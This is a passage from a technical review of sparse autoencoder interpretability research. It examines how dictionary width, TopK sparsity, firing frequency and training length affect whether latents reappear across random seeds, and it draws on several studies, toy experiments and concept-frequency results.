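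Another test by Peng and colleagues also suggests that $k$ isn't the main cause. They call a latent persistent if it has a match in every wider SAE in their series, which doubles in width up to 131,072. When they retrained the narrower SAEs with $k = 128$, 58.7% of latents were persistent at width 4,096 and 39.3% at width 32,768. On a second embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, the figures were 63.6% and 41.5%. The share was lower for the 32,768-latent SAE even though its latents needed matches in only two wider SAEs, compared with five for the 4,096-latent SAE. This test compares SAEs of different widths, so it doesn't directly measure agreement between seeds.

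Much smaller dictionaries can agree very well. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 15 latents on layer 16 of the reasoning model ORZ-7B to sort its reasoning steps into types. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained with five seeds. Across the ten pairs of SAEs, 140 of 150 latent comparisons (93.3%) were matches, with a mean cosine of 0.886. Venhoff and colleagues contrast this with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama 3 8B, but the two SAEs also differ in model and in whether they were trained on token or sentence activations. The search that led to the small dictionary also favoured categories distinct from one another, and distinct latents may be easier to reproduce.

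The 15-latent and 512-latent dictionaries have fewer latents than their activation vectors have entries, while most SAEs have many times more latents than entries. High agreement in such small dictionaries is therefore a poor guide to how widening an SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 latents affects agreement.

Some early results on GPT-2 could also be evidence that narrower dictionaries agree more. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAEs trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, learned similar latents under different seeds. Paulo and Belrose put the agreement in this and one other early study at over 90%, and note that those SAEs were narrower than theirs and used ReLU. The activation function may matter more than the width, since Gerasimov and colleagues also found far more stable latents in ReLU SAEs than in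 TopK SAEs of the same width.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared ReLU SAEs from two seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories and got similar results at 8,192 and 16,384 latents. At both widths, every latent had its own match in the other seed. This is weak evidence that width makes no difference, because matched latents need not be similar.

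### Nine layers at three widths

Gerasimov and colleagues tested widths closer to those normally used. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. As before, a stable latent has a match in at least 95% of the other seeds and an unstable one in at most 5%.

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 | Stable, 32,768 | Stable, 65,536 | Unstable, 16,384 | Unstable, 32,768 | Unstable, 65,536 |
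|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
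| Gemma-2 2B, 7 | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 12 | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, 18 | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The stable share is lower at the widest width than at the narrowest in seven of the nine settings. The average over all nine rises from 50.7% to 52.7% at the middle width, then falls to 47.1% at the widest. Layer 7 of Pythia-160M accounts for much of that final drop. Without it, the averages are 50.6%, 52.2% and 49.0%, so quadrupling the width lowers the average by less than 2 points.

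The average combines large changes in both directions. The stable share rises 21 points in layer 4 of Pythia-160M and falls 17 points in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. It rises only in the two settings where it was lowest at 16,384 latents, and one of the steepest falls is in the setting where it was highest. Widening the dictionary may help settings with low stable shares and hurt those with high ones. But noise would produce some of the same pattern, because a setting that scores low by chance at one width will tend to score higher at the next.

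A wider dictionary can have a smaller share of stable latents without having a larger share of unstable ones. At layer 7 of both GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B, both shares fall as the dictionary widens, and the group between the two cut-offs grows. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, the stable share falls by 17.2 points, but the unstable share rises by only 1.5, and the middle group gains the other 15.7.

A very small change in how often a latent reappears can move it into the middle group. If every latent in a dictionary reappeared in 96% of seeds at one width and 94% at the next, the stable share would fall from 100% to zero, while the share of latents that match in an average pair of SAEs would fall by 2 points. Paulo and Belrose measure this pairwise share, which could in principle move in a different direction from the stable share.

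The endpoint shares do put limits on the pairwise one. Let $S$, $M$ and $U$ be the shares of stable, middle and unstable latents, and let $\bar p$ be the average reappearance probability, which equals the average pairwise share. Then

$$0.95\,S + 0.05\,M \;\le\; \bar p \;\le\; S + 0.95\,M + 0.05\,U$$

For layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, $\bar p$ lies between 66% and 98% at the narrowest width and between 51% and 96% at the widest, which has 65,536 latents. The average pair of SAEs may therefore agree much less at the widest width than at the narrowest, or almost as well.

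### One setting, two results

For layer 7 of GPT-2 at 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues report lower shares of both stable and unstable latents in this table (44.7% and 8.0%) than in their main results (52.2% and 9.8%). They don't explain the difference.

Both the stable and the unstable share are lower here. A change of $k$ is unlikely to be the cause, because a larger $k$ lowers the stable share and raises the unstable one. Longer training and a different cosine threshold also move the two shares in opposite directions.

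Using fewer seeds could lower the share of latents in both the stable and unstable groups. With fewer than 20 other SAEs to compare against, one miss keeps a latent out of the stable group, and one match keeps it out of the unstable group. A latent that reappears 97% of the time would have an 84% chance of counting as stable with 95 other seeds, but only a 74% chance with ten. The paper does not give the number of seeds used to compare widths, so this explanation is a guess.

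The 7.5-point gap in the stable share is larger than the change from quadrupling the width on any of the three GPT-2 layers. If the cause of the gap affected all widths equally, the trends in the table still hold. If the gap reflects variation between batches of training runs, the GPT-2 rows don't show much of a trend. The changes on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M are larger, so such variation is less likely to explain them.

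### The jump on Pythia-160M

At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of unstable latents rises from 9.6% in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 46.8% in one of 65,536. Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the increase. They note only that some Pythia settings depart from the trend in the other models, where deeper layers tend to have fewer unstable latents.

The cut-offs can't have caused this drop in agreement, because by the limits above, the average pairwise share was at least 55.7% at 32,768 latents and at most 54.5% at 65,536.

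The counts are more informative than the shares here. Stable latents increase slightly, from about 18,600 to 20,700, while unstable ones increase from about 3,100 to 30,700. The increase in unstable latents equals 84% of the 32,768 latents that the wider dictionary adds. The extra latents seem to be of little use to the SAE.

This pattern would appear if many latents had died, which AuxK doesn't always prevent, as in Lim and colleagues' SAEs at $k = 256$. But latents can't have died at random in every run, because many live latents would then have lost their counterparts in other seeds, and the number of stable latents would have collapsed. If dead latents explain the pattern, either only the anchor SAE lost many latents, or much the same set of directions survived in every run.

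The extra latents may instead be alive but fit details that differ from run to run. The share of latents that fire in these SAEs would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. Width alone doesn't explain the instability, since at the same width only 4.9% of latents are unstable at layer 4 of the same model and 11.4% at layer 10.

### A smaller share of a larger dictionary

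As a dictionary widens, the number of stable latents can rise even though their share falls. At layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, the share falls from 68.1% to 50.9%, but the number triples. The table below converts some of Gerasimov and colleagues' shares into counts.

| Model and layer | Stable latents at 16,384 | Stable latents at 65,536 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 6,900 | 41,500 | 6.0 times |
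| GPT-2, 4 | 5,600 | 25,400 | 4.6 times |
| GPT-2, 7 | 7,300 | 28,300 | 3.9 times |
| Gemma-2 2B, 18 | 11,200 | 33,400 | 3.0 times |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 8,400 | 20,700 | 2.5 times |

The other four settings fall within the same range. Even the setting with the jump in unstable latents has about two and a half times as many stable ones at the largest width.

A dictionary can still gain fewer stable latents per added latent as it gets wider. If the stable share is $s_1$ at one width and $s_2$ at twice that width, the ratio of extra stable latents to extra latents is $2s_2 - s_1$. For layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, this ratio is 58% for the first doubling and 39% for the second. The embedding SAEs of Peng and colleagues behave similarly. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents adds 86 matched latents for every 100 new ones, and going from 4,096 to 32,768 adds 50.

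We can't tell from these counts whether the wide dictionary keeps the narrow one's latents or replaces them all with a larger set that is also reproducible. The persistence test suggests that it keeps most of them. With the original values of $k$, 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE had a match in all five wider SAEs, as did 69.4% on the Nemotron model. For comparison, 87.0% of the Gemini latents had a match in a single SAE of the same width with another seed. In this series, much of the decline in the share comes from new latents that agree less well rather than from the loss of old ones.

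A wide dictionary can gain stable latents by adding finer versions of what a smaller one already covered, so the number of separate concepts may grow less than the number of stable latents. In their widest Gemini SAE, Peng and colleagues found about 115,000 pairs in which a broad latent, such as one for jazz, usually fires whenever a narrower one does, such as one for John Coltrane.

For someone relying on a single latent, the relevant measure is the share of latents that reappear under a new seed, which is often lower in a wide dictionary. Someone who can train several seeds and keep only the latents that reappear will usually get more of them from wide dictionaries.

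### What else changes with width

At a fixed $k$, quadrupling the width also cuts the average firing frequency to a quarter, so frequency could account for some of the apparent effect of width. Raising $k$ along with the width would keep the average frequency constant, but Paulo and Belrose found that a larger $k$ also reduces overlap. No experiment can change the width while holding both $k$ and the average frequency fixed.

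The effect of frequency is probably small. In Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M, a 22-fold drop in frequency accompanied a drop of 0.05 to 0.10 in average cosine through the middle of the range. At that rate, a fourfold drop would lower the average by roughly 0.02 to 0.04. However, differences between latents in one dictionary may not reliably predict differences between dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues found a much stronger link between frequency and agreement across widths than Lim and colleagues found across seeds. For SAEs of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a latent's frequency predicted whether it persisted in wider SAEs with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92, while firing frequency scored no higher than 0.68 in Lim and colleagues' tests. But the two groups measured frequency differently. Peng and colleagues count a latent as active on a text only if its activation is above the median of all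 positive activations in that SAE, so a latent that fires often but weakly counts as rare. Their measure therefore also depends on activation strength, and mean activation was one of the better predictors in Lim and colleagues' tests.

Each latent also gets less training in a wider dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens by default. At that length, the average latent fires about 3.9 million times at width 16,384 but only about 1 million times at width 65,536. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap rises with training time, so wider dictionaries may agree less partly because their latents are less trained. This would explain little at width 16,384, where the unstable share levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, down from 9.8% after one billion. It might explain more at larger widths, but none of these studies lengthened training in proportion to width.

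The rules for pairing and matching are unlikely to create a trend with width if a study uses the same rules throughout, but they do affect the share of latents that match. On Pythia-160M, EleutherAI tried a looser rule that ignores cosine similarity and counts a latent as shared whenever the encoder and decoder pairings give it the same partner. Even under this rule, more than 30% of the latents were unshared in an SAE with about 131,000 latents.

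The shared fraction can also differ between studies for no stated reason. In the same post, EleutherAI reports 53% for a pair of 32,768-latent SAEs trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M with 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose, who work at EleutherAI, later reported 42% for SAEs that fit the same description. Their paper also requires the two pairings to give a latent the same partner, but this explains almost none of the gap, because the threshold of 0.7 already excludes over 99% of the latents for which the pairings differ. An 11-point difference between two studies that used different widths is therefore not good evidence that width matters.

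The two main studies also disagree about Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary widens, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share at layer 4 rises from 42% to 63%. Their different measures probably can't explain the disagreement. On GPT-2, the figures for the main setting imply that latents in the middle group reappear about 62% of the time on average. If that was also true of the narrow dictionary at layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the middle group's rate would have to drop to about 21% in the wide one for the pairwise share to fall.

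A real difference between the SAEs is more likely. The two teams reconstructed different parts of the model, Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on eight times as many tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a version of Pythia-160M trained on deduplicated data. Any of these differences could matter, and nobody has varied them one at a time across widths.

SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B share a smaller fraction of their latents (30%) than those trained on Pythia-160M (42%), but this difference is even harder to interpret because the model, the training text and the size of the activation vector change along with the width. The number of latents per vector entry is roughly the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. The total number of latents, the model and the text remain possible causes.

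Paulo and Belrose say that smaller models tend to have higher shared fractions, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B, which is many times larger than GPT-2, had higher stable shares at every width. Even its 65,536-latent dictionaries were 48% to 59% stable, compared with 34% to 48% for GPT-2's 16,384-latent ones. A change of model can outweigh a fourfold change in width, so the lower figure for Llama can't be attributed to its wider dictionary.

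## Why would rarity and width affect agreement?

Width and firing frequency are linked, because a TopK SAE allows only $k$ firings on each token however many latents it has. If $\omega_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F}\omega_i \le k, \qquad \bar\omega = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\omega_i \le \frac{k}{F}$$

In a TopK sparse autoencoder, the latents' firing frequencies sum to $k$ unless some tokens have fewer than $k$ latents with positive scores. When the sum is $k$, new latents can fire only if the old ones fire less often. At $k = 64$, the average frequency falls from 0.39% at width 16,384 to 0.10% at width 65,536.

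Rarity or width could reduce agreement between seeds in two ways. The dictionary may have more or fewer latents than the data has directions, or a latent may fire too rarely for training to shape it.

Firing frequency is also strongly skewed across latents. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks the latents of three TopK SAEs by firing frequency and finds that frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent between 1.0 and 1.2, and falls faster among the rarest latents. With an exponent of 1, $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents, about one latent in nine would fire more often than average, and the median latent would fire less than a quarter as often as the average. The skew is milder in the Pythia-160M SAEs of Song and colleagues, where about 22% of latents fire more often than average.

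If low average frequency were the main problem with wide dictionaries, raising $k$ in step with the width should help. Song and colleagues got their best agreement with $k = 20$ at width 16,384 on Pythia-160M and $k = 80$ at width 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B, both of which give an average frequency of 0.12%. This is weak evidence that scaling $k$ with width helps, because 20 was the smallest value they tried, so the best $k$ on Pythia-160M may be lower, and the two SAEs come from different models.

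### Too few latents or too many

Song and colleagues explain disagreement by comparing the width with the number of directions in the data. Nobody knows that number for a language model, so they made artificial data from a known set of random directions. Each data point is the sum of a few randomly chosen directions, each with a random strength. They trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 points with five seeds, then used PW-MCC to compare the SAEs with each other and the same calculation to compare them with the true directions.

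| Width | True directions | Latents | Agreement with the truth | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too large | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

These figures suggest that widening an SAE increases agreement between seeds until it has as many latents as there are directions to learn, and reduces it after that. Up to that point, an added latent can learn a direction that some runs were missing. Any further latents have no direction of their own to learn, so their final positions depend more on the seed.

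A theorem that the team adapts from earlier work on sparse coding gives a reason to expect agreement to peak at the matching width. A dictionary meets the spark condition at $k$ if no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same vector. If two dictionaries of equal width meet this condition, and both rebuild a sufficiently varied set of vectors exactly using at most $k$ latents for each, they must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. An SAE with too few latents can't rebuild the data exactly. An SAE with too many can, but the data won't use every combination of its latents, so the theorem no longer guarantees a unique dictionary.

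The theorem's conditions are far from those of real SAEs. It guarantees uniqueness from a specially chosen set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ vectors, which is 940,800 for the matched toy case, or about 19 times as many as the team used. For $F = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$ it is more than $10^{360}$. Smaller sets may well be enough, as the 0.97 suggests, but real SAEs also don't rebuild their data exactly. The main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. The theorem shows that agreement is possible when there are more latents than vector entries, but not that training on a language model should produce it.

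The three toy cases also differ in more than width. The matched one has vectors of eight entries and three active directions per data point, while the others have eight active directions. Chance agreement is also high in such small spaces. In a nearly identical version of the 80-for-800 experiment, the vectors have 20 entries. Two random sets of 80 directions there would have an average paired cosine of roughly 0.53, and 80 random directions would match the best of 800 others at about 0.67. The measured values, 0.60 and 0.75 respectively, are only a little higher. In this experiment, an SAE with a tenth of the latents it needs recovers very little, and its runs barely agree.

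In the redundant case, the averages of 0.95 and 0.77 also can't be compared directly, because they cover different latents. Only 80 of the 160 latents can have a partner among the 80 true directions, so 0.95 is the average for the best half of the dictionary, while 0.77 is the average for all of it. If the best half agrees between runs at about 0.90, the rest must average about 0.64.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to selection ambiguity, where several latents fit the same true direction about equally well. Copies lower the score when runs make different numbers of them. Suppose there are two perpendicular directions and four latents, and one run learns three copies of $u$ and one of $v$ while another learns one of $u$ and three of $v$. One-to-one pairing must match two copies of $u$ with two copies of $v$, so the average cosine over the four pairs is 0.5. With nearest-neighbour pairing,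 every latent would have a perfect match.

This mechanism, in its simple form, is hard to apply to language models. Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicate latents in their dictionaries, and the two pairing rules give nearly the same matches on GPT-2. A wide SAE would have to use its extra latents in other ways, such as dividing a broad concept into narrower ones differently in each run.

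The predicted peak is also hard to find in real SAEs. Widening often lowers agreement, although it should usually raise it if, as Song and colleagues argue, real dictionaries have far fewer latents than there are concepts. The share of stable latents fell with width on all three Gemma-2 2B layers and rose on layer 4 of GPT-2, even though larger models presumably represent more concepts and so should gain the most from extra latents. In the embedding SAEs of Peng and colleagues, 92% of the 512 latents reappeared, but 512 latents can hardly cover every topic a text might have.

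The artificial data may be misleading here because all 800 directions are equally common. Any 80 of them are about equally useful to an SAE with room for only 80, so different seeds can settle on different sets. If some directions were much more common or stronger than others, SAEs would tend to learn those first under every seed. Very small dictionaries could then agree well across seeds, and much of the disagreement would come from the extra latents in larger dictionaries, since the remaining directions would be about equally useful.

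### How a dictionary divides its latents

Song and colleagues test unequal frequencies by sorting the 800 directions into ten clusters of 80. Each data point draws its eight directions from a single cluster, and the probability of choosing a cluster follows Zipf's law, under which the second most common cluster is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. They then count how many latents the SAE devotes to each cluster and fit the rule

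$$D_i = F\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of cluster $i$ and $D_i$ is its number of latents. An exponent of 1 would divide the latents in proportion to frequency. The fitted $\beta$ is about 1.4, so common clusters receive more than their proportional share. With $F = 80$ and $\beta = 1.4$, the rule gives:

| Cluster | Share of data | Latents | Latents per true direction |
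|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 34% | 38 | 0.47 |
| 2nd | 17% | 14 | 0.18 |
| 5th | 7% | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 10th | 3% | 1.5 | 0.02 |

A proportional split would give the most common cluster 27 latents and the rarest 2.7. The SAEs also recovered the directions of common clusters better than those of rare ones. Rare latents may agree less across seeds because their clusters have many directions but very few latents, so each run may cover different directions.

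The team describes each cluster by its number of latents per true direction. In its account, frequent concepts are stable because they tend to have at least as many latents as they need, while rare ones have too few. But in this experiment even the most common cluster has fewer than half the latents it needs. Even in the steepest distribution the team tried, where the second cluster is a quarter as likely as the first, the fitted rule gives the most common cluster about 61 of the 80 latents it needs. These results therefore support a weaker claim, that common clusters are less short of latents than rare ones.

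The counting method could not have detected a surplus of latents in any cluster. It pairs each latent one-to-one with a true direction and assigns the latent to that direction's cluster, so a cluster with 80 directions can never be assigned more than 80 latents, even if the SAE uses more to represent it. Assigning latents by which clusters activate them gave a less skewed allocation, so the value of 1.4 depends partly on the counting method.

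The team found that having too many latents in a whole dictionary lowers agreement between runs, but this may not hold for each cluster. If it did, agreement would be highest for clusters with about as many latents as directions, and lower for the most common clusters if they had a surplus of latents. In both Pythia-160M studies, however, the most frequent latents agree best, and the fall in agreement that Paulo and Belrose see is in the middle of the frequency range.

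Steeper distributions make the number of latents per direction differ more between clusters, which should strengthen the link between frequency and agreement. But Song and colleagues found that the link stayed weak and nearly disappeared in the steepest case. This may be because almost all latents then belong to a few common clusters, leaving too few rare latents to show a trend.

An SAE that divided its latents to minimize the reconstruction error might also favour common concepts less than the fitted rule suggests. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that can each use several latents, and assumes that the error on a feature falls as $n^{-b}$ when it has $n$ latents. Minimizing $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-b}$ for a fixed total number of latents means that one more latent must be equally valuable everywhere:

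$$b\,p_i\,n_i^{-b-1} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+b)}$$

Here the exponent on $p_i$ is below 1 for any positive $b$. In the ten-cluster example, the best split would give the most common cluster fewer than 27 latents, and only 16 at $b = 1$. The trained SAEs gave it more than twice that. The assumed error curve may not fit this data, since one or two latents can barely reduce the error on a cluster in which every point mixes eight of 80 directions. Or training may not reach the best split because latents for common clusters receive more of the gradient.

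The same analysis suggests how widening an SAE could add latents faster than concepts. If feature frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+a)}$, and $b$ is smaller than $a$, an SAE with $N$ latents discovers a number of features proportional to $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, quadrupling the width would multiply the number of discovered features by only 2.8. The average feature would then have about 40% more latents, and if several sets of latents could cover it equally well, runs with different seeds might learn different sets.

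### A long tail of rare clusters

Song and colleagues built a larger artificial data set with a long tail to imitate language more closely. The probability of a cluster falls with its rank $r$ as $(r+5)^{-1.05}$ up to rank 40,000 and as $r^{-30}$ beyond it. The main text and the table of settings describe 50,000 clusters of eight directions, or 400,000 directions in total, but one figure caption gives 5,000 directions. The larger number must be correct, since 5,000 directions could not form enough clusters for the slope to change at rank 40,000.

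The relationship between frequency and agreement between runs was weak with 80 or 160 latents, moderately strong with 1,000, and strong with 10,000. Song and colleagues conclude that a wider dictionary gives more clusters the latents they need, so agreement improves over a larger part of the frequency range. If the allocation rule also holds here, about 23 clusters would have at least one latent per direction at width 1,000, and about 130 at width 10,000.

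Frequency should then predict reappearance better in wider dictionaries. The closest comparison on real models shows the opposite. In the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, the AUROC of frequency falls from 0.61 with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M to 0.56 with 16,384 latents on Pythia-410M. However, the two sets of SAEs also differ in the model they were trained on, and those for the larger model had half as much training.

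The long-tail experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capacity either. Its training set has 100,000 points, so by the stated probabilities any cluster beyond about rank 9,600 appears less than once on average. An SAE of any width can't learn a cluster that is missing from its training data. Each point also combines eight directions from a single cluster, which contains only eight. If the draw doesn't repeat directions, every point uses the whole cluster, and any eight directions that span the same space can reconstruct the points equally well. The rise in agreement with frequency is therefore poor evidence that the SAEs recover more of the individual true directions.

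### Too few examples to learn from

Rare latents might also disagree across seeds because they have had little training. Apart from AuxK, a latent learns only from tokens on which it fires. Over a billion tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens gets 1,000 examples, while the average latent at width 16,384 and $k = 64$ gets 3.9 million.

When a rare latent differs between two runs, the likelier cause is that neither version has moved far enough from its random starting point. Having few examples doesn't by itself make the runs differ, because the seeds in these studies see the same tokens. Two latents that both fit the same 1,000 examples could agree closely even if those examples were unrepresentative.

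Suppose a latent's direction is a blend of its starting direction, with weight $w$, and a target that both seeds share, with weight $1 - w$. If the two starting directions are perpendicular to each other and to the target, the cosine between the two latents is

$$\frac{(1-w)^2}{(1-w)^2 + w^2}$$

The cosine between two latents reaches 0.7, the threshold for a match, when $w$ is about 0.40 and each latent is about 60% of the way to the target. The cosine rises steeply around that point. Frequent latents would cross the threshold early in training and rare ones later.

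But an optimizer changes the weights once per batch, no matter how many times a latent fired in it, so the number of examples isn't the same as the number of updates. The table compares the batches in the main runs of Song and colleagues on Pythia-160M, Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 and Lim and colleagues on Pythia-70M.

| Model | Tokens per batch | Updates in training | Frequency that gives one firing per batch |
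|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,048 | 244,000 | 488 per million |
| GPT-2 | 8,192 | 122,000 | 122 per million |
| Pythia-70M | 32,768 | 30,500 | 31 per million |

A latent that fires well above the frequency in the last column gets a gradient in nearly every batch, so firing more often adds few updates. On Pythia-70M, even a latent at the 100-firing floor fires about 2.5 times per batch. Lim and colleagues also trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a latent with small gradients can move about as far per update as one with large gradients. Lack of training should therefore hold back only the rarest latents. This fits the evidence that agreement is poor for rare latents and changes little with frequency in the middle of the range.

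It could also help explain why frequency looks more important in Song and colleagues' results. Their batches are 16 times smaller, and many of their latents fire less than once per batch, so a difference in frequency still changes how often those latents are updated. Nobody has varied the batch size to test this.

Comparing the two teams' results also suggests that updates matter more than examples. After 50 million tokens and about 1,500 updates, the average Pythia-70M latent at $k = 64$ had fired about 390,000 times, but only 15% of the labelled latents were stable. The Pythia-160M SAEs were trained for 244,000 updates, and their latents that fired between about 27,000 and 600,000 times over all of training had an average cosine of 0.84. The models and learning rates also differ, but the learning rate was about three times higher on Pythia-70M, which should have sped up training there.

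### Does longer training remove the disagreement?

If rare latents only need more training, longer runs should raise agreement, and nearly every latent should eventually reappear. The first prediction is well supported. Lim and colleagues measured their SAEs at six points between 50 million and a billion tokens. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the stable share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Song and colleagues also found that PW-MCC rose steadily during training and, for some types of SAE such as BatchTopK, was still rising after 500 million tokens.

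Gerasimov and colleagues tested much longer training in their main GPT-2 setting, with separate groups of SAEs for budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly. The extra training therefore seems to have helped mainly latents that already reappeared in some of the other seeds.

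Too little training can't explain a plateau this high. Suppose the unstable 9.8% at one billion tokens were the rarest latents in the dictionary, and a latent becomes reproducible after a fixed number of firings. With ten times as many tokens, a latent could fire a tenth as often and still reach that number. If GPT-2 frequencies are as spread out as those on Pythia-160M, only about 1% of latents would still fire too rarely.

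The unstable latents aren't especially short of examples either. At an average frequency of 0.18%, they fire about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. The average stable latent fires that many times in about 410 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to low-dimensional regions of the activation space that the autoencoder finds under every seed but divides into latents differently.

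High values of $k$ are another counterexample. At $k = 256$, the average Pythia-70M latent fires four times as often as at $k = 64$, so a shortage of examples should be less of a problem. Yet Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable latents was near zero at every point up to a billion tokens. Dead latents explain only part of this, since the surviving latents also agree poorly across seeds.

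Undertraining doesn't explain the effect of width well either. Each latent gets less training in a wider dictionary, so undertraining should make the unstable share rise with width, but that share fell on the GPT-2 layer used for the long runs.

Further training can make some latents less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. In the run they show, all the chosen latents began with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but the probability for some fell after further training. They take this as a sign that less reproducible directions can be useful for reconstruction, in which case training would not be expected to eliminate them.

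## Do the latents that disagree stand for rare concepts?

Some of the latents that disagree between seeds probably stand for rare concepts, but rare concepts don't seem to account for most of the disagreement. The latents that fire least often match worst, but a latent that seldom fires may not represent a rare concept, because how often a latent fires can differ a lot from how often its concept occurs.

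### Concept frequency and firing frequency

Concept frequency is how often something occurs in text, whether or not any latent detects it. A latent's firing frequency equals its concept's frequency only if the latent fires on every occurrence and on nothing else. If ten latents split the occurrences of a common concept evenly, each fires a tenth as often as the concept occurs. Conversely, a latent that responds to many rare words may fire often.

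Peng and colleagues found a common concept split this way when they tested how well the latents of their Gemini SAEs identify words by their first letters. For each beginning, the table gives the share of words that a latent detects.

| Width | Latent | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | words in a- | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | words in a- | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
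| 2,048 | words in ab- | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2,048 | words in ap- | 0% | 0.3% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | words in as- | 3% | 0.3% | 0% | 78% |

In the narrow SAE, one latent covers nearly all words that start with "a". In the wider one, the general latent misses most words in ab-, ap- and as-, which now have latents of their own. These words are as common as before, but each latent covers fewer of them. At much larger widths, one latent again covers most words in a-. The split also disappeared when the team raised $k$ in the narrower SAEs to match the widest ones, so the tight limit on firings per text probably causes it.

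This experiment compares widths, not seeds, but a similar split could produce disagreement between seeds. If one seed had a separate latent for ap- and another did not, that latent would have no match, and its low firing frequency would make it look like it detects something rare. The general latent might still match, because its decoder direction hardly changes between widths even though it stops firing on many of the words. The direction has a weight of 0.91 on the widest SAE's latent for "a" at width 512 and 0.92 at width 2,048.

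Researchers use the term feature absorption when specific latents fire in place of a general one. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because it gets worse with a smaller $k$ and with longer training, yet both changes increase agreement. They also found no absorption in their SAEs, though they warn that the standard test may not suit SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

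### Common concepts are more likely to have a latent

The best-known evidence that concept frequency matters comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each category. For each concept, they ran a short prompt through the model, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet explain what each one responds to. A human rater judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept.

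The team estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Concepts with common names nearly always had a latent, those with rare names often had none, and wider dictionaries covered rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live latents. The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its 50% point was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

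An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Counting names is also imprecise, since a search for the element "lead" finds the verb too.

This result concerns whether one SAE has a latent for a concept, not whether two seeds agree. Suppose each run independently has probability $q$ of learning a latent for a given concept. The chance that one run has the latent and a second lacks it is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.5$, near the break-even frequency. Very rare concepts would cause almost no disagreement, because hardly any run would learn them. But the runs may not be independent. If some concepts are harder to learn than others of the same frequency, every run could miss the same ones.

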